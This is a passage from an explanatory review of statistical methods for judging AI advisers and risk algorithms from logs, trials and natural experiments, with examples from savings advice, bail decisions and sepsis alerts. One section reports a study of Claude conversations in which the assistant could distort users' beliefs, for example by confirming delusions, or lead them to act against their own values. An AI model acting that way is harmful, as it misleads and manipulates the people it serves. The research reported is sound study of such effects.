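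Deciding how similar two replies must be to count as similar takes judgement. A broad definition keeps the weights small but groups together replies that users respond to differently, while a narrow one brings back extreme weights. The new policy's replies must also have at least some similar replies in the log.

In simulations with 1,000 options, this method learned a better policy from 500 records than the other methods did from 8,000. The researchers also tested it on film descriptions, using 1,000 prompts and 50,000 records. On average, it improved on descriptions written without a prompt by five times as much as the other methods did. No viewers read the descriptions. A language model trained on viewers' past ratings scored them, so the test measured simulated ratings rather than decisions to watch a film.

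### Match new replies to old ones by meaning

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, needs no recorded probabilities. It is meant for a company that has human ratings of an old model's replies and a set of replies from a new model that nobody has rated. Automated judges, themselves language models, predict the ratings of both sets. The estimate is the average prediction for the new replies, plus a weighted average of the judges' errors on the old ones:

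V̂(π) = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ))

Here z̃ⱼ is one of the N new replies together with its question, zᵢ is an old one, gᵢ is the human rating and ĝ is the judges' prediction.

To find the weights, the researchers turn each question and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Each of the N new replies has a share of 1/N to pass on to the old replies, and the algorithm minimizes the total distance the shares travel. In the simplest version, each new reply gives its whole share to its nearest old neighbour. If 30 of 1,000 new replies are closest to the same old reply, that old reply gets a weight of 3%. The researchers use a smoothed version, which can split a share among several neighbours.

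These weights always add up to one, so they can't all shrink to zero. But a nearest neighbour always exists, however far away, so the formula produces an estimate even for a model that gives advice the old one never gave. Xiang and colleagues therefore need to assume that the old replies cover the range of meanings in the new ones. They also assume that the judges make similar errors on replies with similar meanings. This second assumption would fail if the embedding put "move your savings" next to "don't move your savings" and the judges were biased towards one of them.

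The matching error can shrink slowly as ratings accumulate. By the researchers' formula, halving this error takes 32 times as many rated replies if the replies vary along five dimensions of meaning.

They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbots gave the better reply. They used it to estimate a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred its reply.

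| Average error in the estimated win rate, percentage points | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance weights | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| A single large judge, uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 |

The models' token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers estimated the importance weights with a classifier. On a second benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the new model, OTROPE outperformed the doubly robust estimate by only about 2 points, and its error varied a lot between runs.

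A win rate measures preferences, not decisions. The same formula could take recorded decisions instead of ratings, but the judges would then have to predict decisions. Xiang and colleagues also evaluate only single replies and leave conversations to future work.

### Let the old system write the new advice

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyLift, a three-step method for finding a better advice policy from a log of free text.

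1. Train a classifier that sorts the logged messages into a few groups, called action codes. The training favours codes that help to predict the response, that reach similar mixes of users, and that are about equally common.
2. Estimate how each kind of user responds to each code, and choose the best code among those the old system used often enough for such users.
3. When a new user arrives, let the old system write messages until one of them has the chosen code, and send that message.

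If the old system uses a code with probability p, the third step takes 1/p attempts on average. An anxious user for whom the policy chooses M would need five attempts on average. The researchers cap the number of attempts and then send whatever the old system writes next. With a cap of ten, about 11% of these users would reach it without an M message.

Writing messages this way avoids the assumption that messages affect users only through their codes. The old system still writes the M messages, so half of them still include the fee warning and 30% of anxious users still move, as in the log. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, without a cap, the policy's value in terms of codes equals its value once it is running. If a different model wrote the M messages, the two values could differ, and the new policy might do worse than the old one.

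The method still needs a log of everything that influenced both the advice and the response. It also can't learn to leave out the fee warning unless the codes separate the two versions. And the company has to keep the old system running, which may be expensive if it has since adopted a better model.

On the film descriptions, PolicyLift raised the average simulated reward from 0.103 to 0.236, while random codes raised it by only 0.012. A version of Kiyohara and colleagues' method reached 0.268, but it used the recorded prompts and its results varied much more between runs. Schweisthal and colleagues also had a language model write headlines for real articles and simulated the readers' responses. PolicyLift's learned codes mattered much less there, improving the result by 0.048 compared with 0.040 for random codes, a difference within the margin of error.

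### Ten turns of advice

In a conversation, the user's answer to one reply affects what the adviser writes next. Suppose the savings assistant flips a coin at each of ten turns to decide whether to argue for M or S, and an analyst wants to know what would happen if it argued for M every time. Only one conversation in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would follow this plan. A log of 1,000 users would contain about one such conversation, which would get a weight of 1,024. If the assistant chose M with a probability of 20% at each turn, only one conversation in about ten million would follow the plan.

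Per-step weights use more of the data. A response at turn t can't depend on advice that comes later, so its weight needs only the ratios up to that turn:

ρₜ = Πⱼ₌₁ᵗ π(aⱼ | hⱼ) / π₀(aⱼ | hⱼ)

where aⱼ is the advice at turn j and hⱼ is the conversation before it. Half of the conversations then help to estimate the response after the first turn, a quarter help with the second and an eighth with the third. Cha and Cha (2025) describe similar running products for health apps and warn that they become unstable if the app uses probabilities as extreme as 0.1 or 0.9.

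This helps if users respond during the conversation, for example if the analyst wants to know how often they open a link. Estimating a decision made after the tenth turn still requires all ten ratios. If only the last three pieces of advice affected the decision, one conversation in eight would be usable, but an argument from the second turn may well still influence the user at the end.

A company that wants to know the value of a whole plan should therefore randomize the plan, as Luettgau et al. and Akbulut et al. did with their system prompts. Suppose half of the users get a prompt that argues for M throughout and the other half get one that argues for S. In estimating the value of either plan, each conversation that followed it has a weight of 2 and every other conversation has a weight of 0, whatever their length. Flipping a coin at every turn spreads the conversations over more than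 a thousand plans, which leaves almost no data on any of them.

### The effect of one message

A micro-randomized trial randomizes a person's advice each time an occasion for advice arises. It estimates the effect of one message at that moment, which requires far less data than estimating the effect of a sequence of messages.

*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) analyses a trial of Drink Less, a smartphone app for people who want to reduce their drinking. At 8 pm every day for 30 days, the app randomly chose whether to send each participant no notification (40% probability), a standard one (30%), or one from a set of newly written messages (30%). This produced 10,470 randomized occasions from only 349 people.

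The outcome was whether the person opened the app within the hour. People did so on 3.6% of evenings without a notification. A standard notification made opening the app 3.6 times as likely, and a newly written one made it 3.3 times as likely. The trial didn't show which worked better, and Lin and Qian calculate that reliably detecting a difference of this size would take 1,197 participants. The results also don't show whether anyone drank less.

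Lin and Qian call the quantity they estimate the causal excursion effect, because it describes a brief departure from the trial's usual routine. Up to a given evening, the person has received whatever random mix of messages the trial produced. The effect compares sending a message that evening with sending none:

effect = log [ E(Yₜ | message at t) / E(Yₜ | no message at t) ]

Here Yₜ is 1 if the person opens the app and 0 if not. Analysts can calculate the effect for everyone or only for people with a certain history, such as those who ignored the previous message.

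This is different from the effect of sending a message every evening. Suppose a savings app sends reminders on a random half of all days. A reminder makes a user 5 points more likely to log in that day if there was no reminder the day before, but only 1 point more likely if there was one. After the first day, the trial would find an average effect of 3 points. If the company then sent reminders daily, it would gain 5 points on the first day and 1 point on each later day. A trial can also underestimate the effect of daily messages, if an argument has no visible effect until the user has heard it several times.

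The effect of one message also gets harder to estimate as the outcome takes longer to appear. If the outcome were whether someone opened the app within the next three days, Lin and Qian's method would use only evenings followed by two evenings without a notification. These make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the total, and each would count 6.25 times.

### Two trials with language models

*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) reports a micro-randomized trial that compared ways of choosing and writing messages that encourage exercise. The trial enrolled 93 people, of whom 54 took part actively, and collected 941 ratings over 28 days. Each day, every active participant received a message from one of five systems, chosen at random. Two systems sent fixed templates, and in the other three GPT-4 Turbo wrote the message using what the person had reported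 about their day.

Participants rated the messages for acceptability on a five-point scale. The templates averaged 2.6 and 2.8, and the personalized messages averaged 3.8 to 3.9. The templates were also much shorter, so people may have preferred the personalized messages because they contained more detail. The ratings don't show whether anyone exercised more.

The researchers also surveyed participants' motivation before and after the month, but could match the two surveys for only 28 people and found no clear change. A larger sample would not have shown which system was best for motivation, because everyone had received a mixture of all five. To measure such a slow effect, the researchers would have had to keep each person on one system for the whole month.

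In one of the five systems, a separate algorithm chose among four types of message, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing the user with others, and GPT-4 Turbo only wrote the message. These messages received the same average rating as those for which GPT-4 Turbo also chose the type. This result is useful for anyone designing a log, because having a separate algorithm choose the type keeps the propensities easy to calculate.

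In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026), 25 psychotherapy students practised on simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities. The activities differed in whether students received AI feedback and whether they reflected on particular things they had said or on the session as a whole.

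Students found the review most useful when they got feedback and compared their own words with the AI's suggestion. They rated it 5.9 out of 7, 1.29 points higher than reflecting on the whole session without feedback (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). But they rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and those who skipped the rating may have had a lower opinion. A software bug also hid the reflection questions on 48% of the occasions in the comparison condition.

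The trial also measured what students did in their next session. After the preferred activity, students asked fewer strong questions, one of four skills a classifier scored. With four skills and several activities to compare, one such result can easily be chance. It could also mean that students were trying techniques the classifier didn't recognize. Either way, the high ratings are not evidence that the students had become better therapists.

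Louie and colleagues also recorded how the AI's suggestions changed what students said they would do. Students who saw a suggestion rewrote 15 of the 17 responses they reconsidered, while those who saw none rewrote 5 of 10. In 10 of those 15 rewrites, students combined the suggestion with their own words, and in the other 5 they copied it. These results come from the few students who completed the exercises, who were probably keen.

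### Seven users of a health coach

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, tried to evaluate new policies for a chatbot using only its log. Seven students discussed data from their phones and watches with the chatbot and rated 280 of its replies. The researchers asked what would have happened if the chatbot had used a tool at every turn or had never used one. The tools included a web search and a data-analysis program.

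The chatbot had not recorded any propensities, so the researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct them. For the decision to use a tool, the reconstructed probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. The researchers also capped the weights at 50. Both the reconstruction and the cap can bias the estimates, and 280 ratings from seven people are too few to show by how much.

Always using a tool scored highest, at 0.30 (interval 0.001 to 0.52), on a measure that combined user ratings, tool success and engagement. Never using a tool scored 0.04, and the two intervals overlap. The ranking also depends on the researchers' choice to give tools more weight for users who knew more about health. Before this weighting, always using a tool had a lower estimate than never using one, both for user ratings and for the rest of the score.

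Ozolcer and Bae also report that constant tool use would help some kinds of users and harm others. They divided the users into four groups averaging fewer than two people each, so a difference between groups could simply be a difference between two individuals.

Even with thousands of users, their calculation would not give the value of a coach that always uses tools, because it weights each turn separately and assumes the old chatbot handled the conversation up to that point. A user who had already sat through nine slow web searches might respond differently to the tenth. As the researchers acknowledge, the estimates apply to single turns, and the outcomes were ratings and technical scores, not the students' decisions about their health.

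## Work without a planned experiment

Some advisers follow fixed rules. The risk assessment used in Dane County, for example, gives the same recommendation to everyone with the same record. Public bodies often prefer such rules because anyone can check them. Other advisers give advice only when asked, so the people who receive it have chosen to. In both cases, the analyst has to rely on assumptions or find an event that varied the advice by accident.

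### What the data alone can settle

Suppose the savings assistant says M to all 500 confident users and S to all 500 anxious ones. 350 (70%) of the confident users and 50 (10%) of the anxious users move their savings. Reweighting can't show how anxious users would respond to M, because none of them heard it.

Under "M to everyone", the 350 confident users would still move, and anywhere from none to all of the 500 anxious users would move too, so the value of this policy lies between 0.35 and 0.85. By the same reasoning, the value of "S to everyone" lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The effect of M relative to S is therefore between 0.35 − 0.55 = −0.20 and 0.85 − 0.05 = +0.80.

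These are bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the stated assumptions. With a fixed rule and a yes-or-no decision, the bounds on the effect are always 100 points apart, because one of each user's two potential decisions is missing. They always include zero, so we can't tell from the log alone whether M encourages or discourages moving. The bounds on a new policy's value are closer together when the policy change is smaller. If the company gave M to only 50 of the anxious users, they would be 5 points apart.

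Mild assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. If M never makes anyone less likely to move than S does, the effect lies between 0 and 80 points. McLaughlin and Spiess make a similar assumption about recommendations in general, that they can push a decision-maker only towards the recommended action. If confident users are also at least as likely to move as anxious ones after the same advice, the effect lies between 0 and 60 points. The naive comparison of 70% with 10% gives 60 points, the top of this range. Either assumption could be wrong, since an anxious user may resist when an assistant presses her to invest.

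### Limits on how fast responses change

A more detailed log can shrink the bounds further. Suppose the assistant scores each user's confidence from 1 to 10, with 100 users at each score, and says M to users who score 6 or higher and S to the rest. After M, 60% of users with a score of 6 move, and the share rises by 5 percentage points with each higher score, reaching 80% at 10. After S, the shares who move at scores 1 to 5 are 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 30%.

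An analyst might assume that the chance of moving after the same advice changes by at most λ between neighbouring scores. If m(s) is the chance that a user with score s moves after M, then

maxₖ [m(k) − λ|s − k|] ≤ m(s) ≤ minₖ [m(k) + λ|s − k|]

where k runs over the scores at which the assistant gave M. With a limit of 15 points, between 30% and 90% of users with a score of 4 would move after M, because they are two steps away from the 60% at score 6.

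| Limit per score | Anxious users who would move after M | Value of "M to everyone" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0–100% | 35–85% |
| 15 points | 18–93% | 44–81.5% |
| 10 points | 30–88% | 50–79% |
| 5 points | 45–75% | 57.5–72.5% |

The true value is 50%, which lies outside the narrow range given by a limit of 5 points. The analyst could not detect this error from the log, because the responses to M that it contains do change by exactly 5 points per score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, allow for this by tripling the largest change they observe between neighbours. Here that gives a limit of 15 points, which is large enough, but the factor of three is a rule of thumb.

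They use such bounds to look for a better advice policy that can't do worse than the existing one. Suppose the company wants as many users as possible to move. With a limit of 15 points, at least 45% of users with a score of 5 would move after M, compared with the 30% who move after S. At a score of 4, at least 30% would move after M, compared with 15% after S, and at a score of 3, at least 15% compared with 5%. Switching these three groups to M would add at least 40 movers. At scores 1 and 2, M might persuade nobody, so the assistant keeps saying S. The new policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the existing one only if the 15-point limit is right.

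Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to part of the bail assessment, a flag that warns of violent crime if a person has at least 4 of 6 possible points. The Dane County trial had randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, but nobody with 3 points got a flag. If a violent crime counted as less than 11 times as bad as a flag, the researchers found it safe to flag only people with all 6 points, which would remove 95% of the flags. If it counted as worse than that, they kept the existing threshold.

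The lenient rule came out best mainly because the researchers had assigned a penalty to each flag. When they instead penalized the judge's demand for cash bail, they found no new scoring rule that was safely better after allowing for chance. The assessment had changed the judge's decisions too little for the data to guide a redesign.

### Cases on either side of a threshold

An algorithm with a fixed threshold gives different advice to nearly identical people just above and just below it. Comparing these two groups is called a regression discontinuity design. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) uses the example of an algorithm that recommends jail above a certain risk score, and treats a case right at such a threshold as having a propensity of one half.

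In the savings example, 60% of users with a score of 6 move after M, and 30% of those with a score of 5 move after S. Part of this 30-point gap arises because the first group is more confident. To remove that part, an analyst can draw a line through the two scores nearest 5.5 on each side and extend both lines to 5.5, where they reach 57.5% and 37.5%. The difference of 20 points is close to the true effects, which are 20 points at a score of 5 and 15 at a score of 6. This estimate would be a poor guide to users with a score of 1, for whom the true effect is 10 points.

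Other things may also change at the threshold. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending lenient bail, which requires no money, for arrested people with a risk score below 14 out of 24. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. After the change, people just below the threshold were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than people just above it. But people above it were also labeled "high risk", and more of them had a felony conviction.

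Before June 2011, both differences already existed and the jump at the threshold was 6.5 points. Subtracting that jump leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of people with a score of 14 who got lenient bail. Albright lowers this estimate to 30–40% because the new law also required judges to consider the risk labels, which some had previously ignored.

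Threshold comparisons become harder when an adviser keeps updating its score. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses hospital software that sends an alert when a patient's score reaches a threshold. A patient's highest score shows whether an alert ever went out, but the alert can affect later scores. Suppose the threshold is 7. If nurses respond and the patient recovers, 7 remains her highest score, but if the treatment fails, her score may climb to 10. Patients whose highest score is at or just above the threshold would then mostly be those the treatment helped, which makes the alert look better than it is.

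### Invite some people to ask

When people choose whether to consult an adviser, users and non-users differ in ways that logs don't capture. Someone may open a savings assistant because she has just inherited money or quarrelled with her husband about the mortgage. Recording the assistant's full input doesn't solve this, because the input determines what advice she got but doesn't show why she asked for it.

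A company can avoid the problem with an encouragement design, in which it invites a random group of people to use the adviser without denying it to anyone else. Zhou (2023) writes in *Mind the Gap* that online businesses use these designs widely because they don't have to withhold new features from customers. Suppose a bank makes the savings assistant available to 1,000 customers and invites a random half of them to use it.

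| | Invited | Not invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 500 | 500 |
| Used the assistant | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) |
| Moved their savings | 220 (44%) | 200 (40%) |

Suppose that 70 of the 100 uninvited users moved their savings, compared with 130 of the 400 uninvited non-users. That is a gap of 37.5 points, but the users may have been keener to invest from the start. The random invitation provides a fairer comparison, called an instrumental variable estimate:

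effect of use = effect of the invitation on decisions / effect of the invitation on use = (0.44 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10

The invitation led 200 more customers to use the assistant and 20 more to move their savings. If the invitation affected decisions only through the assistant, those 20 must be among the 200, so using the assistant raised those 200 customers' chance of moving their savings by 10 percentage points.

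This is the effect on customers who use the assistant only if invited. It doesn't apply to the 20% who use it without an invitation, whom an overseer may worry about most, or to the 40% who ignore the invitation. A bank that controls only its invitations may care more about the 4-point effect of inviting everyone.

The calculation also assumes that the invitation makes nobody less likely to use the assistant, and that it has no direct effect on whether people move their savings. Zhou considers the second assumption usually reasonable for encouragements, but an email with the line "Is your money working hard enough?" could lead people to move their savings without using the assistant. If it did so for 5 of the 500 invited customers, the assistant would be responsible for only 15 of the 20 extra movers, and its effect would be 7.5 points.

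Dividing by 0.40 also magnifies chance errors. The 4-point difference has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the estimated effect of 10 points has a standard error of 7.8 points. The bank would need about 16,000 customers to reduce that standard error to 2 points.

### Rollouts and outages

A launch can also mean that people begin receiving advice at a time they didn't individually choose. The simplest analysis compares decisions before and after the launch. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked into jail in a large Texas county just before and just after judges began receiving risk scores. After the change, judges released more people without a money bond, and fewer were detained. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from the effects of anything else that changed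 at the same time.

Comparison with a group that the launch didn't affect helps to rule out other explanations. Albright used Kentucky's high-risk cases, which got no recommendation before or after June 2011. In low- and moderate-risk cases, lenient bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points more than in high-risk cases. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but less than three months of earlier data were available to check that. Under the law, police were also to issue citations instead of making arrests for some offences, so Albright excluded those.

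In a staggered rollout, the adviser launches in different places at different times. Suppose the savings assistant launches in the east in January and in the west in July, and in each region it raises the share of movers by 5 points in the first six months and by another 5 in the next six. From January to June, the west is a good comparison group for the east. From July to December, both regions gain 5 points, so an analyst who compares the west with the east would conclude that the assistant has no effect. Only places that don't have the adviser yet are a safe comparison.

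An outage takes the assistant's advice away for a few hours. If the outage is unrelated to what users want to ask, an analyst can compare people who tried to log in during it with people who logged in at the same hour on other days. But a user who can't reach the assistant may wait until evening or ask another AI, so the comparison shows little about how people would act if they never had the assistant. Outages caused by heavy traffic are even less informative, because the people who rush to log in during a market crash, for example, aren't typical users.

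Permanently withdrawing advice gives people time to adjust. Albright cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after an algorithm stopped recommending release. The algorithm's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the end of release recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

### Risk scores in courts

These studies differ on how strongly courts respond to algorithms. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores, with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In an earlier version, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

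Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

The large effect in Kentucky may reflect how far the advice was from existing practice. The state recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in 32%. The Dane County judge already gave signature bonds to three quarters of people without seeing the algorithm's advice, so there was less room for change. Albright also argues that a lenient recommendation protects judges, who can point to it if a released person commits a crime.

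That protection may matter more at some times than at others. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, but their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. An estimate from an election year could therefore be wrong for the following year, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

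When a judge detains a defendant, researchers can't observe how that person would have behaved if released. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, which helps with this problem because strict and lenient judges then receive similar defendants. The behaviour of people whom only the lenient judges release shows how some of the strict judges' detainees would have behaved. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

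Random assignment is less useful for measuring the influence of advice. If a bank randomly assigns customers to staff who consult an AI often or rarely, the two groups of customers are alike, but the staff who use the AI often may also be younger or more persuasive.

### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

If nothing varied the advice by accident, an analyst can still calculate how strong an unrecorded difference between people would have to be to overturn a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Take the 42-point gap between recipients of M and S in the original savings log, and suppose the log doesn't record confidence. The part of the gap that a hidden trait creates is roughly

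difference in how common the trait is × difference it makes to the chance of moving

Confidence was 60 percentage points more common among recipients of M and raises the chance of moving after S by 50 points, so it accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30 points of the 42-point gap. Another trait with the same 60-point difference would have to raise that chance by 70 points to explain the whole gap.

Another method limits how much hidden traits could have changed the odds of receiving M. Half of all users received it, so the overall odds are even. If hidden traits could at most double or halve them, each user's propensity was between 1/3 and 2/3, and each recipient stands in for between 1.5 and 3 users. The lowest possible value of "M to everyone" gives the 310 movers the smallest weight and the 190 others the largest:

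(310 × 1.5) / (310 × 1.5 + 190 × 3) = 45%

By the same method, the highest value of "S to everyone" is 33%, so M still raises the share of movers by at least 12 points. If hidden traits could triple the odds, the lowest value for M would be 35% and the highest for S would be 43%, so M might even discourage people from moving. The conclusion that M raises the share no longer holds once hidden traits can change the odds by a factor of about 2.6.

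Confidence changed the odds by a factor of four, from even to 4 to 1 for confident users and 1 to 4 for anxious ones. Yet the true effect is still positive, at 15 points. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the hidden trait separates movers from stayers perfectly, so failing the test doesn't prove a result wrong. Whether 2.6 is reassuring depends on how strongly hidden traits could plausibly affect the advice. Traits the log records, such as age, can give some idea of that.

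### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her own values. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.

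The data support claims about what happens in conversations and on which topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The exact rates are less certain. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076% marked severe.

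The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

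However, the figures could overestimate or underestimate Claude's influence. Someone who regrets sending Claude's message to a former partner might have sent an angrier one without it, and someone with a conspiracy theory may have believed it before the chat. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow what users did later. It also wouldn't detect a user whom Claude persuaded to choose a different pension if the user was happy with the choice.

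In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the models. The mix of users who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

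Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for harm. This doesn't show that they preferred the harmful features, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

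## Judge an updated adviser from an earlier trial

A trial of an AI adviser usually tests one version. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a randomized trial typically takes at least a year, by which time the model may be outdated. AI Consult, for example, ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Hospitals can't run a new trial for every update, so they need to know what the old trial implies about the new version.

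An analyst could run the new model on the cases from the old trial and assume that, where both models give the same advice, people would respond as they did in the trial. The methods for reweighting logs make the same assumption, that a user's response to M doesn't depend on which policy sent it.

### The same advice from a more reliable adviser

People may respond differently to identical advice if they trust one adviser more than another. A nurse who has heard ten false alarms in a shift may ignore the eleventh, even if a far better system would have raised the same alarm for the same patient.

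Chen and Oberst (2025) show in *Just Trial Once* that judging a new system by matching its outputs to those in an earlier trial can be badly misleading. Suppose a trial compares hospitals where a system never raises an alert with hospitals where it raises one for every patient. Any future system's output for each patient would match one of the two groups, so if only the output mattered, this trial would be enough to estimate the effect of every possible alert system. But clinicians would soon ignore a system that raised an alert for everyone, so the trial would provide little evidence about a good one.

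In Chen and Oberst's causal model, a patient's outcome therefore depends on the adviser's general quality as well as its output:

Y = f(a, x, m, ε)

Here, a is the model's output, x is the patient information the model uses, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. The model's performance, m, is a single number, such as its accuracy or the share of its alerts that are correct. The trial randomly assigns hospitals to different models or to no model. Each model always gives the same output for the same patient, so some outputs may never occur for some kinds of patients.

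Chen and Oberst assume that, for the same patient and the same output, better performance never leads to a worse outcome:

if m₁ < m₂, then Y(a, m₁) ≤ Y(a, m₂)

This doesn't mean that a better-performing model always gets better results, because it also gives some patients different outputs.

Another assumption is that one output is neutral, meaning that clinicians who receive it act as they would without a model. The neutral output could be "no alert" or a diagnostic model's decision to leave a case to the doctor. Under this assumption, the hospitals without a model show what happens to every kind of patient after the neutral output. Finally, outcomes must have a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

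These assumptions give bounds on the average outcome under a new model. If the new model gives a patient the neutral output, the analyst uses the average outcome of similar patients who received that output in the trial. For any other output, the lower limit is the average outcome of similar patients who received it from a worse model, and the upper limit is the average outcome of those who received it from a better model. If the trial included a model with exactly the same performance as the new one, the average outcome of similar patients who received the output from that model is used for both limits. Where the trial has no suitable comparison, the analyst uses the lowest or highest possible outcome.

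### Raising or lowering an alert threshold

Suppose a trial randomly assigned hospitals to work with or without a system that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system alerted clinicians to patients with high or very high scores. The numbers in this example are invented and don't include random variation.

| Risk score | Share of patients | Survived without an alert | Survived with an alert |
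| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 75% | 98% | Unknown |
| Medium | 5% | 90% | Unknown |
| High | 10% | 80% | 84% |
| Very high | 10% | 60% | 70% |

Overall, 92.0% of patients survived in hospitals without the system and 93.4% in hospitals with it.

The hospital is now considering raising the threshold so that only very high scores trigger an alert. A larger share of the alerts would be right, so the new version performs better by that measure. Everyone else would get the neutral output, and the trial shows how they would fare. Among patients with very high scores, at least 70% would survive, because the alert would come from a better system. The upper limit is 100%, because the trial included no system better than the new version. Overall survival would be between 93.0% and 96.0%. The new version would therefore save at least one more patient in 100 than no system would, but the trial doesn't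 show whether it would save more patients than the old version.

Lowering the threshold to include medium scores is harder to assess. No patient with a medium score received an alert in the trial, so the share who would survive after an alert could be anything from 0% to 100%. These patients make up 5% of the total, so they alone add 5 percentage points to the width of the bounds on overall survival. If the new version performed exactly as well as the old one, there would be no other uncertainty, and overall survival would be between 88.9% and 93.9%.

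But a lower threshold usually brings more false alarms. The old survival rates of 84% and 70% would then be only upper bounds for patients with high and very high scores, and the trial would give no lower bound for them. The lower bound on overall survival would fall to 73.5%, the rate if every patient with an alert died.

Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow their bounds without further assumptions, but acknowledge that the bounds are pessimistic. An analyst might reasonably assume that no patient fares worse with an alert than without one. Overall survival would then be between 92.0% and 93.9%.

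### The more accurate model may save fewer lives

In a simulation, Chen and Oberst divided patients into four equal groups with a 90%, 70%, 60% or 50% chance of falling ill. Alerts raised survival by at least 50 percentage points in the three lower-risk groups, but by little more than 10 in the 90% group, because clinicians were already watching those patients. The simulated trial included one model that flagged the 70% group and another that flagged the 60% and 50% groups.

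The table compares two new models that were not in the trial. Its figures are calculated from the survival rates that Chen and Oberst assumed, so they have no sampling error.

| Groups the new model flags | Accuracy in predicting illness | Bounds on survival | True survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 70% | 62.5% | 36.1–62.5% | 48.1% |
| 70%, 60% and 50% | 47.5% | 70.4–82.5% | 71.1% |

A hospital that chose the more accurate model would lose 23 more patients in every 100. The bounds don't overlap, so the hospital could pick the right model without another trial. This works because the two trialled models together flagged every group that the better new model flags.

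### When trust makes a mistake worse

Better performance probably hurts in some cases, because even a reliable model is sometimes wrong. A radiologist may accept its mistaken diagnosis even though she would have overruled the same diagnosis from a model she didn't trust.

Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) therefore change the assumption in their extension, *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*. They assume that better performance can only help when the output is right and can only do harm when it is wrong. They also measure performance separately for different kinds of patients, because a radiologist may learn that a model is good with young patients and poor with old ones.

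They also assume that, for the same patient, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. To use this assumption, the analyst must know the correct answer for the people in the trial, such as the diagnosis recorded at discharge. The prediction must also not affect the correct answer.

With this assumption, the trial sets limits on how many patients would have survived with alerts that nobody received. Suppose the records show that one in five patients with a medium score had sepsis. Without an alert, 70% of those with sepsis survived, compared with 95% of the others. An alert would have been right for the patients with sepsis, so at least 70% of them would have survived with one. It would have been wrong for the others, so at most 95% of them would have survived.

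Survival after an alert in the medium-score group as a whole is then between 14% and 96%, and the group adds 0.041 to the width of the bounds instead of 0.05. The improvement is small because no assumption yet limits the harm a false alarm can do. If the hospital also assumed that false alarms harm nobody, survival in the group would be between 90% and 96%, and the group would add only 0.003.

### How much the bounds shrink

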